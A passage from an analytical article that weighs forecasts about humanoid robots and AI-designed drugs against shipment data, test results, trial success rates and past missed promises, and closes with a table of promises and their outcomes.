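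The date Huang gave has almost arrived. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, published on 3 December, DeGeurin (2026) reported that robots had learned to fold a single towel and described this as progress on one of their trickiest tasks.

#### Who doubts the dates

Several of the doubters build robots. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose machines work in warehouses, told MIT Technology Review that useful robots in homes were ten years away. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January that no company making humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Musk has also claimed that robots will surpass human surgeons within five years. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg dismissed this as hype in an interview with The Robot Report.

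Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, has changed his estimate of when humanoid robots will have their breakthrough. In August he defined the breakthrough as a robot that could enter an unfamiliar home and do about 80% of what people asked. He thought this would take two to three years if progress was fast and five to ten if slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). He spoke the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when the company already had investors' money.

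Less than two months later, TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reported that he thought the breakthrough could come "within one or two years". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had impressed him so much that he thought its successor might solve the problem directly. He may be right to revise his forecast after such a large advance in AI, but a forecast that changes this much after one software release is too unstable to plan around.

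#### What the robots do in paid work

Manufacturers shipped roughly 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese companies made nearly 90% of them. Counterpoint Research reported that AgiBot alone shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026, and that worldwide shipments had grown by nearly 300% in a year.

At that rate, Musk's million a year is not absurd as a production target. To go from 15,000 robots in 2025 to a million in 2030, output would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year. That is slower than the current pace, although Tesla would have to make the million by itself. Brooks mentions another chief executive who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, so shipments would have to keep almost quadrupling every year, and most of the robots would have to go to American homes.

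However, shipments are a poor measure of useful work, because many of the robots go to laboratories and universities, or to companies that use them for shows and to collect training data. Agility's robots move bins. Musk said in January that only some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. Ang describes a Shanghai hotel where five robots greet guests, deliver room service and clean. UBTECH sent more than 1,000 humanoids to factories in 2025, but one of its researchers called this an early stage, and many of the tasks still required a human operator, according to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*.

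The American company 1X sells a $20,000 home robot called Neo, which also needs a remote operator for most tasks. Neo could fulfil a promise of "robots in homes" even though the customer would, in effect, be hiring a remote worker.

#### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

*15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a video of a robot can show the one success in 100 attempts. The company that made it may also have arranged the room to suit the robot or edited out the pauses. But even an honest demonstration doesn't show how quickly small errors add up.

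Suppose a robot must get all 20 steps of a chore right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it finishes the chore with probability p^20.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing a 20-step chore | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 100 |
| 99% | 82% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.1 |

A robot that looks competent at every step can therefore fail at most chores, and test results fit this pattern. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford report in which the best success rate was 89.4% on RLBench, a set of short, tidy tasks, but only 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, which is based on long household activities. Both tests use simulated robots, so broken hardware can't explain the difference. Small errors adding up could produce a gap this large by themselves, though different teams took the two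 tests and the tasks differ in other ways too.

Real robots are also slow. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a test in which the start-up Physical Intelligence taught a robot chores such as peeling oranges and turning a sock inside out. The robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person. With failed attempts included, each finished chore would take roughly 8 to 19 times as long.

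Factories are easier for robots than homes because a robot can practise the same few movements. In June AgiBot's robots completed more than 64,000 manufacturing tasks in a six-day livestream with a 99.99% success rate, or about six failures. Luck can hardly explain so many successes, so this is strong evidence about those tasks. But the company chose the tasks, and its staff had spent a month preparing in eight-hour night sessions. A factory owner also wants to know how fast and how cheaply the robots work.

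Developers can't train a robot in every kitchen it might work in. According to MIT Technology Review, the best current systems can do complex tasks that people have shown them but will probably fail at anything outside their training. Physical Intelligence thought one of its robots had gone beyond its training when it almost managed to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company later found a small amount of related training data that might explain the result.

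Yao thinks more data and larger models will solve this, as they did for chatbots. Hurst calls the premise fundamentally flawed. If Yao is right, progress could be sudden, which would affect the dates. Even then, a robot that passed Wang's test would get one request in five wrong. That error rate is too high for a machine that carries hot pans, though it is acceptable in a chatbot.

Safety is another obstacle, and better AI can only partly remove it. Industrial robots have a stop button that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto somebody. Brooks notes that many companies are making lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall. But these robots are too weak to help an old person out of bed, one of the main jobs companies want humanoids to do.

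So a promise that thousands of humanoids will do a few repetitive factory jobs by 2031 is quite credible. Useful home robots that work without a remote operator are much less certain by then, and the Neura promise has almost no chance of coming true as stated.

### AI-designed drugs

Companies have been promising AI-designed drugs for about a decade. In the mid-2010s the American company Recursion set out to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases within ten years. In January 2020 Andrew Hopkins, then head of the British company Exscientia, said that AI could be creating all new drugs by the end of the decade.

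The largest claim comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs. In April 2025, when an American television interviewer asked him about the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

#### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body, often a protein, that they want a drug to act on. Chemists look for a compound that affects it, improve the compound and test it in animals. Human trials then have three phases. Phase 1 tests mainly for safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. A widely used estimate, which researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010, gives these typical figures:

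| Stage | Years | Share of projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound | 1 | 80% |
| Choosing a lead compound | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving it | 2 | 85% |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | about 4% |

About 12% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91). Later industry figures are lower, around 8%.

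AI has shortened the stages before human trials. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule. The company had a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, whereas the first three stages in the table take four and a half years. It reports that 22 candidates between 2021 and 2024 usually took 12 to 18 months.

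Saving three years would cut the total from 13.5 years to 10.5. If AI made everything before phase 1 instantaneous, the remaining stages would still take eight years. A five-year promise about a new drug is therefore credible only if the drug is already in human trials or AI also makes the trials much faster.

#### Whether AI-designed drugs work better

AI could save even more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail. A 2024 analysis of molecules from AI-focused companies found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2. If they did as well as other drugs in later stages, about 22% of those entering trials would reach the market, almost twice the usual share. The phase 1 result is promising because it suggests that AI helps to avoid toxic compounds, but ten drugs are too few to show whether the phase 2 success rate differs from the usual 34%.

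Most drugs fail in Phase 2, often because the target doesn't matter enough in the disease. Designing a better molecule can't correct that mistake. AI could help by choosing better targets, but people still have to take the drug before anyone knows whether the choice was right.

The early record is mixed. Exscientia's first AI-designed drug entered human trials in 2020, but the company's partner dropped it after phase 1. A skin treatment from BenevolentAI failed in phase 2 in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion abandoned its most advanced candidate, a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Recursion's ten years passed without an approved treatment for any of the 100 diseases. Hassabis said Isomorphic's first drugs would be in human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026.

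Two candidates have done much better. In 2025 Insilico published results from a 71-patient trial of its lung drug, rentosertib. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group had lost about 20 millilitres. The trial was small and short, so a larger one could still give a disappointing result.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further ahead. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and said it would apply for approval. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-designed drug. At the start of 2026 no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug. A first approval by 2031 is likely, at least if zasocitinib counts.

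AI succeeded faster with an existing drug. In February 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a treatment for Covid. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it in May 2022. Doctors already knew its risks and manufacturers were already making it, so the developers could skip most of the stages in the table.

#### Ending disease within a decade

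Hassabis's claim requires far more than a few approvals. About 95% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases have no approved treatment. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year. If each one treated a different rare disease, covering the rest would take more than 130 years, or 13 years at ten times the current rate. A treatment isn't always a cure, and although some drugs treat several diseases, many diseases need more than one drug.

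Optimists can reply that the old process won't last. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had made for his mutation in about six months. If regulators approved the general method instead of each version, companies could treat many rare diseases without thousands of separate trials. Better drugs could also get through trials faster, as Amodei argues, though not if the disease takes years to appear, as dementia does.

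A cure alone isn't enough to end a disease. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the 20th century, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Many patients are never diagnosed or stop taking the drugs too soon. Powerful AI could bring a large increase in new treatments by 2035, but it is very unlikely to end all disease by then.

| Promise | Promised date | Outcome | Main cause |
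|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Better at some narrow tasks, while the number of radiologists has grown | Narrow software, slow hospitals and a job that involves more than reading |
| Ordinary people use self-driving cars | 2017 | Driverless from 2020 in one city, 14 cities by 2026 | Rare events and the need to prove safety |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None that year | Cars still needed a supervising driver |
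| Humanoids match human ability | 2026 | Simple tasks, often with a remote operator | Unreliable outside their training |
| Treatments for 100 genetic diseases | About 2025 | None approved | Most drugs fail in human trials |
| The end of disease | About 2035 | Not yet due | Trials, and getting treatments to patients |
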